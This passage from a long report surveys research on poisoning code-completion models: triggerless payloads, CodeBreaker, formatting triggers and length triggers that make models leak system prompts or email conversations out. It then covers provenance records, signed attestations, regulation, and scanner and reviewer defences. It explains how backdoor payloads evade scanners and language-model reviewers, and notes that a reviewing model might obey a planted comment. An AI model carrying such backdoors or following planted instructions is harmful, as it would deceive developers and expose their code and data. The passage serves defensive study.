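The only trace in such a sample is the unsafe function. An auditor with a trustworthy copy of the original dataset could find every change by comparison. Without a copy, the auditor sees what looks like careless programming. The attack is meant to evade checks for triggers or other suspicious patterns. Improta considers static analysis a suitable defence because it looks for known unsafe functions.

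Improta's paper describes a plan and reports no results, but experiments on code completion show that poisoning can work without an explicit trigger. Aghakhani and colleagues, for example, measured a 41.88% success rate for openly insecure code in an attack where an ordinary programming task was enough to produce the payload.

In the 2024 study, the researchers tested CodeBreaker in the same way on the Flask task. For 38% to 41% of prompts, depending on the version, at least one of fifty completions contained the payload. This combination is harder to audit than either attack alone because the only trace is the odd wording of the payload, with no trigger to search for and no insecure call that a scanner recognises.

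### Code formatting as the trigger

Many Python programmers use a formatter, a program that standardises line breaks, indentation and spacing. *Poison with Style* describes a backdoor that developers activate just by running Yapf, a popular formatter. When a developer's file has Yapf's layout, the poisoned model is much more likely to write code with a weakness the attacker chose.

The trigger is consistent formatting, which is normal in good code, and it leaves no suspicious word or line in the training data for a search to find. Of the 100 leading Python repositories the researchers examined, 68% enforced a particular style for contributions. The attack is meant to work without the attacker having to get special text into a developer's prompt.

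The payload is easier to find. The researchers had a language model generate insecure code and used CodeQL, a code scanner, to select the vulnerable samples, so an auditor with the same scanner would find them again. Comparing the flagged samples with the rest should then reveal the trigger, because the vulnerable ones have Yapf's layout and their secure counterparts don't.

Victims wouldn't have the data to make this comparison. In the scenario the researchers describe, the attacker fine-tunes the model privately, publishes only the finished model on Hugging Face, and advertises it as secure.

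The experiment also used a large amount of poisoned data. Each training set contained 13,638 to 32,706 samples for one weakness, about half of them poisoned. Before training the model on these sets, the researchers had trained it on more than 100,000 real files to teach it to recognise different styles. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a few dozen Yapf-formatted files in another corpus would have the same effect.

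Cross-site scripting had the highest success rate. On real files involving the relevant kind of task, the model wrote vulnerable code for 95.2% of the prompts with the trigger style and 9.5% of the others. On 1,000 random real files, the figures were 83.2% and 0.6%. For improper input validation, a failure to check data before using it, the success rate fell from 94.9% on prompts generated in the same way as the training data to 46.8% on the random files. SQL injection was harder to teach, with success rates of 67.2% on the generated prompts and 1.0% on the random files.

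The paper reports an average loss of 5.4% on standard coding benchmarks, but its own results show a larger loss. On HumanEval, the original model solved 85.4% of the tasks and the five poisoned models solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. On MBPP, another collection of Python tasks, the score fell from 90.5% to between 80.7% and 84.4%, so every poisoned model lost more than six percentage points. Anyone who compared a poisoned model with the original on these benchmarks would have reason to investigate further.

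### Input length as the trigger

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the input's length as the trigger, regardless of the prompt's wording or layout. The poisoned models behave normally until the input reaches a certain length, such as 90 tokens. This works because a language model needs each token's position to understand word order, and it can infer the input's length from those positions.

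An experiment supports this explanation. The researchers gave a poisoned model inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, which are normally too short to activate the backdoor. When they spaced the position numbers three times as far apart as usual, without changing the words, the model gave the attacker's answer every time.

The basic tests used text classification, such as assigning news articles to topics. With 90 poisoned samples, the attack succeeded on an average of 91.43% of inputs that met the length condition. The poisoned inputs were normal texts of natural length, so a search for rare words or odd phrases would find nothing. But each sample had a wrong answer, so an auditor who checked the answers could find them and might then notice that the errors occurred only at certain lengths.

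In another test, the models learned to reveal the system prompt, the hidden instructions that an application's developer gives a model. The training answers are easy to spot, even though the questions aren't, because each answer introduces the system prompt and then repeats it.

Adding ordinary long samples with correct answers weakened the backdoor only a little. When Wen and colleagues added 100 of them, the success rate was still 94.90% for a trigger that required a minimum length and fell to 78.12% for one that required an exact length. A large corpus would probably contain far more than 100 clean samples above any minimum length, and the experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor would still work with that many.

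The researchers also tested whether later clean training would remove the backdoor. They used a dataset of programming tasks to teach a model to reveal its system prompt, then fine-tuned it to classify news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time, and the model's accuracy on news articles was almost the same as that of a model with no backdoor.

A length trigger can also activate in normal use, once a conversation becomes long enough. A poisoned model produced a command to email the conversation to an outsider in 75% of 32 simulated conversations of at least 700 tokens. Coding assistants often receive long inputs, so the same could happen to a developer working on a large file. But none of the experiments made a model write insecure code, so they don't show how many poisoned samples that would take.

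### Traces by class of attack

The evidence for every class comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers poisoned models they controlled. In the table, "trigger only" means that the trigger can't be seen in a single sample, although the payload or a wrong answer may be visible.

| Class of attack | Visible unsafe code | Rare token | Unusual line | No feature that sets a single sample apart |
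|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open payload with a fixed trigger | Yes | Sometimes, such as the name of another project | Yes, such as a repeated comment or an unrelated call | No |
| Covert | Yes, in a docstring | No | Yes, a whole program in a docstring | No |
| TrojanPuzzle | In part, with one word missing | Yes, a random word in the gap | Yes, a whole program in a docstring | No |
| CodeBreaker | Yes, but disguised | Sometimes, such as an encoded library name | Yes, such as a library loaded by name | No |
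| Dead code or renamed identifiers as triggers | Depends on the payload | Yes, if a new name is peculiar | Yes, for dead code | Trigger only, if the new name is ordinary |
| Unsafe equivalent without a trigger | Yes | No | No | Yes, compared with honest insecure code |
| Code formatting as the trigger | Yes | No | No | Trigger only |
| Input length as the trigger | Not tested | No | No | Trigger only |

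## How can an organisation establish where its training data came from?

An auditor can compare a sample with a trustworthy original, or find other files from a suspicious account, only if the organisation kept records while it collected the data, because much of the evidence disappears later. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on provenance in language models, notes that data sources change over time and that earlier versions may become inaccessible.

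### A record for one sample

The record below describes a file like the Flask profile page. The project is fictional, and real digests are much longer.

```yaml
sample: flask-004217
source:
  host: GitHub
  repository: example-org/guestbook
  commit: 7c1e...a90b
  path: app/views.py
  author: A. Example
  published_by: account "aexample"
  committed: 2021-05-14
  retrieved: 2026-09-03
  licence: MIT
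  archive_id: swh:1:cnt:3f9d...c214
  sha256: b81a...06ef
transformations:
  - step: convert to UTF-8
    tool: clean.py, commit 51d0...77e2
    output_sha256: 40c7...d1b8
  - step: remove comments
    tool: strip.py, commit 51d0...77e2
    output_sha256: 96aa...3e05
  - step: cut to 2,048 tokens
    tool: split.py, commit 51d0...77e2
    output_sha256: e2b5...880c
used_in: fine-tuning set 2026-09-b
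```

The commit identifies one exact version of the repository. The repository's name isn't enough, because its owner can change the files at any time.

The author's name and the date on a commit are weaker evidence than they look, because Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, lets whoever makes the commit enter any name, email address and date. The record therefore also includes the account that published the code and the date the organisation retrieved it, neither of which depends on what that person entered.

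Each transformation has its own digest, so an auditor can run the same version of `clean.py` on the original file and check that the output matches the digest. If it doesn't, something other than the recorded step has changed the sample. An employee or a compromised script could insert a payload while preparing the data. The source repository would still be clean, and only the later digests would reveal the change.

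Other kinds of sample need different fields. The record for a contractor's sample should identify who wrote it and which delivery it came in. The record for model-generated code should include the model's version and the prompt. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that training on generated data adds a second layer of unknown sources, since the developers of the generating model may not have disclosed what that model was trained on.

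These records take up little space. At about a kilobyte each, records for the 1,080,606 files that the 2024 attack study collected would fill roughly 1 gigabyte, compared with 8 gigabytes for the code itself. They are most useful after somebody has found a poisoned file. The organisation can then search the `published_by` field to find every other sample from the same account, and check `used_in` to see which models it may need to retrain.

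### Digests and pinned versions

SHA-256, the method in the example, turns a file of any size into a 64-character digest. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest. Adding even the two quotation marks from the SQL injection payload described earlier would change the digest completely.

An organisation can cover a whole dataset by writing a manifest, which lists every sample's digest in a fixed order, and then computing the digest of that list. If anyone adds, removes or alters a sample, the manifest's digest changes, and comparing the old and new manifests shows which samples differ. For 80,000 samples, the manifest is a text file of about 5 megabytes.

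Version pinning means requesting one exact version of a dataset instead of whichever is newest. Hugging Face stores datasets in Git repositories, and its standard loading function fetches the latest version unless the user specifies another. A full commit identifier is a better choice than a branch or tag name because it always refers to the same files, while the publisher can point a branch or tag at different ones.

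Digests would also defeat an attacker who buys an expired domain and changes what it serves. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises anyone who publishes a list of web addresses to include a digest for each item. Users should discard any download that doesn't match. This protects them only if the material was clean when the publisher computed the digest. It can't help with data crawled directly from the web, because nobody has made a trusted reference copy of that data.

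### Software Heritage and The Stack v2

Public code often has an independent reference copy. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that the French research institute Inria launched in 2016, copies repositories from GitHub and other sites, including their history. It keeps these copies when the originals disappear, so an auditor may be able to examine a project that GitHub has deleted.

The archive gives every file an identifier made up of `swh:1:cnt:` and a 40-character digest of a short header and the file's bytes. The `1` is the scheme version, and `cnt` stands for content. Anyone with the file can recompute the digest without trusting the archive. Directories and commits have similar identifiers. A commit's identifier depends on all the files in that version and on the commits before it, so changing an old file would also change the identifiers of later commits.

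The digest here is SHA-1, which is older than SHA-256. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. Making a new file with the same digest as somebody else's existing file is much harder and remains impractical, but recording a SHA-256 digest as well is prudent.

To check the example record, an auditor would fetch `app/views.py` from the archive at the recorded commit and compare it with the file that the organisation originally downloaded. If a dataset's publisher had replaced `render_template()` with the jinja2 call, the two files would differ. The auditor can also check when the archive first visited the project. If the commits are dated back to 2018 but the first visit was last month, the history may be false, although the archive may not have found the project sooner. Software Heritage preserves code without vetting it, so a file can match the archived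 copy and still be malicious.

The Stack v2 shows that even a very large dataset can record where each file came from. BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, built it from the Software Heritage archive and used it to train the StarCoder2 models. The published dataset contains archive identifiers and metadata, and users fetch the code separately. The metadata lists each file's repository, path, commit, detected licences and the date the archive visited. This openness has made the dataset useful to other researchers. For example, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) used 10 million snippets from it to develop a tool that matches generated code to possible sources.

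BigCode also left out code files with non-permissive licences, removed near-duplicates and discarded files that looked machine-generated or had extremely long lines. Developers could ask to have their code excluded. BigCode masked personal information, such as email addresses, in the training data and scanned the data with antivirus software.

Some of these filters would probably hinder a careless attacker. Near-duplicate removal, for example, should reduce each set of TrojanPuzzle's near-identical copies to one file, unless the attacker starts from different originals. The antivirus software looks for known malware, so it is unlikely to flag a web page that calls jinja2 directly. None of the filters was designed to remove insecure code, and *Poison with Style* easily found vulnerable files in The Stack.

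Few organisations could document this much code on their own. Inria's CodeCommons project, which has funding from the French government, is extending the Software Heritage archive so that model developers can share one documented source of code and metadata.

### Bills of materials for datasets

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a product. Companies already use them for software, so that when somebody discovers a flaw in a library, they can look up which of their products contain it. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both can now describe datasets and models as well as software.

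In CycloneDX, a dataset can be listed as a component with a version, supplier, licence and digest, and a model's entry can refer to the datasets used to build it. SPDX 3.0 has separate fields for datasets, including how the data was collected, how it was processed and its known biases. An organisation that learned of a poisoned public dataset could search its bills of materials for the dataset's name and find the affected models within minutes.

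These entries normally describe a dataset as a whole, so an auditor still needs the manifest and the individual records to find one Flask file. A supplier can also leave out an embarrassing source and still produce a valid bill of materials. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) argue in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that developers rarely use cryptography to tie their claims about a model's data and training to the files in question. Without that link, a customer can't be sure that the paperwork belongs to the model it downloaded.

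### Signed attestations, step by step

Tan and colleagues propose attaching signed claims to every model. The claims about training cover the datasets (with their versions, digests and sampling rules), the training scripts, the software environment, and settings such as the learning rate and random seeds. They also cover the hardware, the start and end times, and digests of the training log and the finished model. Other claims cover details of the release, such as the file format, whether the download contains custom code, and the results of security scans.

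The training claims use in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain. An in-toto attestation identifies its subject by digest and makes a claim about it, for example that the model with digest A was trained on the dataset whose manifest has digest B. The release claims go into a CycloneDX 1.6 bill of materials.

The signature comes from Sigstore, a free signing service. Whoever trained the model logs in with an existing identity, such as a company email account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that expires within minutes. The signer uses it to sign the attestation, and Sigstore adds an entry to a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The signer therefore doesn't have to guard a secret signing key for years.

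A customer recomputes the digest of its copy of the dataset, checks the signature, and reads the signer's identity. It must then decide whether to trust the signer, because an attacker can upload a poisoned dataset with a valid signature.

Tan and colleagues propose building these checks into a "promotion gate" that everything must pass before it enters training or deployment. The gate allows, blocks or quarantines each item and logs the reasons. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model for fine-tuning in a file format that can run code when opened. The gate quarantines the model until somebody repackages it safely or supplies the missing provenance.

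The four-page position paper includes a plan for experiments but no results, so it doesn't show how often the gate would hold up harmless material or how much work the quarantine would create. Tan and colleagues don't assume that signed provenance will usually be available, and they acknowledge that such a gate can't fully detect backdoors.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature identifies the signer and shows that the bytes haven't changed since they were signed, but the signer may never have read the code. The table describes an organisation that has pinned its versions and kept a record like the example for every sample.

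| What happened | What the records reveal |
|---|---|
| Somebody altered the dataset after its publisher signed it | The digest doesn't match |
| A new owner changed a repository after it appeared on a list | The current files don't match the recorded commit |
| An employee altered samples while preparing them | Rerunning the recorded steps gives a different result |
| An attacker published a poisoned repository before anyone collected it | Every digest matches, but the record identifies the account |
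| An attacker took over a genuine maintainer's account | Every digest matches, and the account looks trustworthy |
| A contractor signed and delivered poisoned samples | The signature is valid and identifies the contractor |
| Somebody poisoned the base model | Nothing, since the records cover only the fine-tuning data |

Provenance records don't show that a file was malicious from the start. This is a serious limitation because publishing a malicious repository is the easier attack for an outsider. When a case involves accounts or contractors, the records are still useful for finding related samples after another check has found a problem.

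The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that customers consider requiring dataset and model providers to certify formally that their systems are free of "known compromised data". A supplier that had never looked for poisoned samples could honestly sign this if it knew of none. The agencies also suggest that suppliers describe their filtering methods and provide test results, which would give a customer more to judge.

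### Cryptographic proof that a model used a given dataset

A signed claim about training may also be false, since a supplier could publish the manifest of a clean dataset and train on a different one. Examining the finished model won't reliably reveal this. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that tests for whether a particular record was in the training data can neither reliably confirm nor refute it. The paper instead proposes that the supplier commit to a dataset in advance and then prove that the training used it.

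The commitment relies on a Merkle tree. The supplier computes a digest of each sample, pairs the digests, computes a new digest of each pair and repeats the process until one value, the root, is left. Changing any sample changes the root. To prove that a sample belongs to a tree of 80,000, the supplier needs to reveal at most 17 other digests, because 17 rounds of pairing are enough for up to 131,072 samples.

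During fine-tuning, the system produces a zero-knowledge proof for every training step. The proof lets someone check, without seeing the data, that the step used samples from the committed dataset and changed the model according to the declared rules. The system then merges these proofs into one for the entire run. It can also enforce quotas, such as a limit on how much of the training comes from one source.

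Creating the proofs takes much longer than checking them. Akgül and colleagues report proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per training step with inputs of 2,048 tokens. The final proof is about 4 to 6 megabytes, and verifying it takes less than 200 milliseconds. At that speed, proving 10,000 training steps one after another would take 47 to 87 hours.

The method covers only LoRA and similar kinds of fine-tuning, which train a small set of the model's parameters. It also replaces some calculations with approximations that are easier to prove, which raised perplexity by 2% to 3%. The researchers reported these results themselves in a preprint, using instructions in English and other languages, not code.

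For an organisation that buys a fine-tuned model, such a proof would rule out training on an undisclosed dataset, but not poisoning. If the committed dataset contained 160 planted files, the proof would confirm that the model had trained on them. The proof also starts from a public base model and doesn't cover that model's own training.

### How well real datasets are documented

Many published datasets lack even basic information. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviews datasets of software vulnerabilities, which researchers mainly use to develop tools that find and fix flaws. An auditor might also use these datasets to test a scanner, and a company might fine-tune a code model on them.

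The review examined 111 papers in detail. Overlap between training and test data was a possible problem for 90 datasets, and 49 of them didn't address it. More than a quarter didn't state whether other people could obtain the data. Only 12 of the 24 datasets that reproduce vulnerabilities in runnable form were publicly available.

The labels are often unreliable too. Nong and colleagues cite earlier research that found label accuracy below 60% in widely used collections. One cause is that some datasets label every function changed in a security fix as vulnerable, although developers often change unrelated functions at the same time. An auditor who measures a scanner against such labels may badly misjudge its recall or precision.

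Most datasets of code samples also separate the code from its surroundings. Of the 41 in the review, only 3 kept each sample in its deployed form. A function cut out of its file is harder to trace to a project unless the dataset's creators also recorded the commit and path. It is unclear from the review how many did so, since its "provenance" category covers only whether a human or an AI system wrote the code.

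### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets separate data rules for general-purpose AI models and high-risk AI systems. Under Article 53(1)(d), providers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of open-source models must also publish the summary, because the exemption in Article 53(2), as reproduced on the data protection website RGPD, covers only the duties in Article 53(1)(a) and (b).

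The summary has to follow an official template. The European Commission states in its *General FAQ* on the subject that the purpose is to make training data more transparent and to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) adds data protection to those rights. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the template requires a list of the websites that supplied the most data.

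The summary that the Act requires would be of little use in a search for poisoned code. It could list GitHub as a single entry, even if the training data came from hundreds of thousands of repositories, and it doesn't have to identify individual files or include digests.

The rules for high-risk systems come closer to what an auditor needs. Article 10 requires appropriate management of training, validation and test data, and RGPD's *Article 10 Data and data governance* lists "data collection processes and the origin of data" as part of this. On poisoning, the European Commission's *Article 15* says technical measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or pre-trained components, so the duty could extend to a poisoned base model.

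These requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The amending law has been in force since July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

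The delay happened partly because technical standards were late. Companies therefore still have no settled list of measures that would satisfy Article 15, and the Act itself doesn't mention digests, attestations or any particular test for poisoned data.

An ordinary coding assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, since helping programmers isn't among the uses in Annex III. The omnibus also clarifies that features intended only to assist users or automate work don't count as safety functions of a product. A code model that forms part of a high-risk system could be treated differently.

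Good records could also matter in an investigation. For systems it directly supervises, the EU's AI Office can inspect a company's data and order the company to keep whatever is needed to assess compliance, but the company can only keep provenance records it has already made.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

A company that fine-tunes somebody else's general-purpose model could become the provider of a new one and have to publish its own training summary. The Act doesn't specify when this happens. In 2024, the law firm Taylor Wessing thought it likely that anyone who fine-tuned an existing model to create a new general-purpose model would count as a provider.

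The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a much higher threshold. As a rule of thumb, the company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Its duties are then limited to the modification, so the summary would need to cover only the new data. If the company can't find out how much computing power the original took, the guidelines provide fixed thresholds instead.

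Fine-tuning on a typical code dataset takes far less than a third of the computing power used to train the base model. The 2024 attack study used 80,000 files, each truncated to at most 2,048 tokens, so three passes through them came to at most about 490 million tokens. For a model of a given size, computing power grows roughly in line with the number of tokens. If the base model had been trained on 1 trillion tokens, fine-tuning would therefore reach the threshold at about 330 billion tokens, nearly 700 times the study's total. Most organisations that adapt a code model will therefore have no duty under Article 53 to disclose their fine-tuning data.

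### Official advice in the United States and from OWASP

The guidance from the NSA, CISA and the FBI is voluntary for most organisations but more specific than the EU law. It recommends a signed database in which users can add entries but not change existing ones. Whoever creates or revises data should sign that version, and a resized or otherwise altered item should become a new entry with a note of what changed. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the organisation should abort the run and audit the entire database.

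The agencies describe filtering data at the scale of the open web as "a best-effort endeavor" and don't prescribe a method. Organisations that can't check web-crawled datasets properly should avoid them until better ways of establishing trust exist. For those that do use them, the guidance suggests accepting an item only if it appears on many different websites. This test seems less suitable for code, because programmers copy insecure snippets from one another and an attacker can publish the same file under many accounts.

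The US standards body NIST recommends in SP 800-218A, its 2024 publication on secure development practices for generative AI, that developers analyse training and fine-tuning data for signs of poisoning and tampering before use, and that they track its provenance where they know it. OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models includes data and model poisoning. To address this risk, OWASP's recommendations include vetting data suppliers, using version control for datasets, and recording the data's origins and transformations in a format such as CycloneDX.

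NSA, CISA and FBI recommend adding more clean data so that it outnumbers a small group of poisoned samples and the model "forgets" them. This advice looks doubtful because results that Souly and colleagues published five months later suggest that clean data mixed with poisoned samples offers very little protection. Clean data helped more when it came after the poisoned samples, but an organisation would have to know which samples were poisoned to arrange them in that order.

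## What can code scanners and reviewers find?

A poisoned repository can have a flawless provenance record, so an auditor also needs to examine the code itself. Scanners can quickly check a whole training set, but they are designed to catch programmers' mistakes, so they report insecure code without indicating whether anyone planted it.

### Matching patterns in code

The simplest check is a text search. Searching for `jinja2.Template` finds the unsafe version of the Flask profile page, along with every comment that mentions the call. Semgrep avoids the comments by matching the structure of the code. A rule for the Flask example needs only one line:

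```
jinja2.Template(...).render(...)
```

The dots stand for any arguments, so the rule works whatever the template and variables are called. Semgrep can also calculate simple values. According to its own description, a search for the number 2 will match `x = 1; y = x + 1`.

Bandit, a free scanner from the Python developers' group PyCQA, handles only Python. It converts each file into a syntax tree, which represents the code's structure, and runs a set of small checks on the tree.

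### Following data through a program

Some code is dangerous only because of where its data comes from. A database query built from fixed text is harmless, but the same query built from text in a web address can allow SQL injection. Data-flow analysis traces values from an untrusted source, such as `request.args.get("username")`, to a dangerous operation. GitHub's scanner, CodeQL, can do this by converting the code into a database and running queries on it.

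Semgrep can also trace data, but its free edition analyses only one function at a time, according to its documentation. The company warns that this edition "will miss many true positives" in security work and recommends its paid product, which traces data across functions and files.

The paid product may not help much with isolated training samples. If a sample contains only a function that looks up a username, it doesn't show whether the username comes from a stranger or from the program's own settings. The code that calls the function may be in a file that nobody collected.

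### Which tools can handle fragments

Many samples are fragments that won't compile because they lack the rest of their project. Infer, Meta's code analyser, needs a project that compiles (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Trustworthy LLMs for Code*). According to GitHub's documentation, CodeQL can analyse C, C++, C#, Java and Rust without building the program, but has to build programs in other compiled languages, such as Go and Swift. Python has no build step.

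Bandit only needs code with valid syntax. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran it on more than 100,000 separate functions. Improta, who chose Semgrep partly because it works on raw code, incorrectly listed Bandit among the tools that often need compilation or type information.

Even parsing can fail if an organisation has cut its files to a fixed length, since a sample may end halfway through a statement. It's better to scan the whole files first and carry the results over to the samples.

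| Check | What it can see | Does the code have to compile? |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, free edition | Known unsafe patterns, and data flow within one function | No |
| Bandit | Known unsafe patterns in Python | No, but it has to parse |
| CodeQL | Unsafe patterns and data flow across a program | Not for Python, C, C++, C#, Java or Rust |
| Infer | Bugs in a complete project | Yes |
| Antivirus software | Known malware | No |
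| Searches for secrets or invisible characters | Passwords, keys and characters that a reader can't see | No |
| Near-duplicate detection | Groups of similar files | No |

### Malware, secrets, invisible characters and copies

Antivirus software compares files with signatures, which are distinctive traces of known malware. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports a scan of 654 million files with ClamAV, a free antivirus program, and an additional set of signatures. The scan removed 59,442 files, or 0.009%.

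Developers of code models also search for passwords and keys, mainly to protect privacy. For its earlier model *SantaCoder* (2023), BigCode ran a tool called detect-secrets on 400 files likely to contain personal information, then corrected the results by hand. *Granite Code Models* (2024) describes how IBM replaced keys and passwords with placeholders. Replacing a key protects its owner but may not remove a payload. If an attacker wants the model to write encryption keys directly into programs, a sample with a placeholder where the key was still teaches it to do so.

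Some Unicode characters have no visible width, and others reverse the direction of text for languages such as Arabic. In source code, they can make a line look different from what the computer processes. A search for their character codes finds all of them, and source files rarely need them. None of the attacks described earlier depends on invisible characters, but the search takes almost no effort.

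Near-duplicate detection breaks each file into short, overlapping runs of text and looks for files that share most of them. Organisations usually keep one file from each group and delete the others. An auditor should record the groups first, because deleting the copies removes the evidence that links the planted files. In the 2024 attack study, removing duplicates could still have left about 20 poisoned files, one for each original the researchers had copied.

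### Semgrep against triggerless poisoning

The counts used earlier to define precision and recall come from Improta's 2025 study of triggerless poisoning. She also ran Semgrep on clean data and on data with higher poisoning rates, each time with rules for well-known categories of weakness.

| Poisoned share | Poisoned samples found | Clean samples flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
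| 0% | None present | 91 of 1,200 | – | – |
| 5% | 35 of 60 | 80 of 1,140 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 73 of 120 | 62 of 1,080 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 149 of 240 | 38 of 960 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Nobody had disguised the payloads, so the missed samples probably matched no rule. By contrast, a single rule found every openly poisoned Flask file in the experiment by Aghakhani and colleagues. A scanner's recall for an attack depends heavily on whether somebody has written a rule for the weakness the attack introduces.

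Recall barely changed as more samples were poisoned, which makes sense because Semgrep examines each sample separately. Precision improved largely because there were more poisoned samples to find. This improvement is less useful in practice because a real attacker would probably poison far fewer than 20% of the samples.

The false positive rate also fell, from 7.6% to 4.0%, possibly because the poisoning replaced safe code for security-sensitive tasks. Such code may be especially likely to trigger a rule by mistake.

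Semgrep still performed better than the two statistical methods in the study, and it didn't need a trained model. The samples were short, and many came from collections made for security research. Results on whole files from ordinary projects could be quite different.

Semgrep did much better in a study of ordinary code, *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025). Two researchers inspected 400 of its findings, with a third settling disagreements, and judged 97.75% correct. But they were checking whether the code had the reported problem, not whether anyone had planted it. More than half the problems in the dataset were also easy to confirm, because they were lapses in good practice such as opening a file without specifying its text encoding.

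The choice of scanner also matters, because a clean result from one doesn't mean that another would find nothing. *Poison with Style* tested Meta's CodeShield on vulnerable code written by poisoned models. CodeShield detected 75% of the code that let an attacker run system commands, but none of the code with cross-site scripting, improper input validation or path traversal (a flaw that exposes files outside the intended folder). CodeQL had flagged the training samples that led the models to write the vulnerable code.

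### Why rewritten code escapes the rules

*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* sorts scanner rules for 247 weaknesses into those that match particular text, those that match particular constant values, and those that trace how data moves through the code. Every rule depends on some recognisable sign in the code, so an attacker can often evade it by writing code that behaves the same way without that sign.

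To catch such code, a scanner would have to work out more of what the program does when it runs, which takes time. According to its documentation, Semgrep leaves out some kinds of analysis to stay fast and simple, including pointer analysis, which works out when two names refer to the same object. A more thorough scanner would miss less, but no scanner can determine the behaviour of every possible program.

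An attacker can also run the free scanners before publishing anything. CodeBreaker's payloads passed Semgrep, CodeQL, Bandit and two commercial products.

Scanners become more useful once an auditor has found one of the rewritten samples by other means. Wang and colleagues propose turning the pattern behind each newly discovered problem into a simple rule, such as a CodeQL query, and scanning the rest of the data with it. If an attacker used the same disguise in all the planted files, the scan would find them all.

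### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review a sample's code and comments without a rule for each weakness. In the 2024 attack study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 detected all the payloads from the earlier attacks, including those hidden in docstrings. However, they missed the CodeBreaker payloads written to get past them.

This failure shows that an attacker could defeat those models by testing against them, but not how often they would miss a payload from someone who hadn't. Yan and colleagues repeated in 2026 that rewritten payloads can evade language models, but they cited earlier work and didn't test newer reviewers. Models have become much better at security work since GPT-4, so the old results are a poor guide to what a current model would catch. The results are still a reason to keep the choice of reviewing model private, and perhaps to use more than one.

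Reviewing a whole fine-tuning set this way is feasible. The 80,000 truncated files in the 2024 study contain at most 164 million tokens. A corpus of hundreds of millions of files would be far more expensive to review. The reviewing model might also follow an instruction in a comment, such as one claiming that a security team has already approved the code. Reviewing each file with and without its comments would be a sensible precaution.

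### Developers as reviewers

People are too slow to read every file in a large dataset. At one minute per file, one person would need about 33 40-hour weeks to read 80,000 files. Wang and colleagues suggest inspecting a sample of a large corpus to estimate its quality. This is reasonable for common problems but less so for rare ones. If 160 of the 80,000 files were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would contain two on average, and the reviewer would still have to recognise them.

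Developers often don't recognise insecure code when they aren't looking for it. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues tested this with 30 professional developers, 12 of them security specialists. The participants wrote Python code to encrypt social security numbers, query a database and look up an internet address. Ten had a poisoned assistant that wrote code from a description, ten had a poisoned assistant that completed their code as they typed, and ten had no assistant. The researchers didn't tell the participants the assistants were poisoned.

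| Flaw | Accepted from the code-generation assistant | Accepted from the code-completion assistant | Written without an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| ECB encryption | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| System command injection | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Everyone who used the code-generation assistant accepted at least one planted flaw, including the group's four security specialists, two of whom accepted all four flaws. The difference from the group without an assistant was large for ECB encryption, but there was no difference for SQL injection because nine of the ten developers without an assistant wrote vulnerable queries themselves.

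These developers were trying to finish a program, whereas someone reviewing training data would know to look for security flaws and would presumably find more. The groups were also small. Still, the SQL result suggests that an ordinary programmer isn't necessarily a good reviewer, since people are unlikely to notice a flaw they would write themselves. Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people, mostly students with some paid programming experience. Of those who replied to a follow-up email, 91.9% hadn't heard of poisoning attacks on coding assistants.

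Wang and colleagues expect even experienced developers to have trouble confirming vulnerabilities. They suggest giving reviewers a checklist of specific safeguards, such as checking that an index is within range, instead of asking them whether the code is vulnerable. For the Flask page, reviewers would check whether the code escapes the visitor's name.

### Deleting everything a scanner flags

An organisation could delete everything a scanner flags, without trying to tell poisoned code from careless code, and accept losing some good samples. The evidence suggests that this makes a model's code somewhat safer and does little harm to its general ability.

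In the largest test, Improta and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack. They then deleted the 219,723 functions that Semgrep had flagged and another 37,253 with invalid syntax, and fine-tuned a second copy on the rest. Both models wrote functions from the same 551,641 descriptions.

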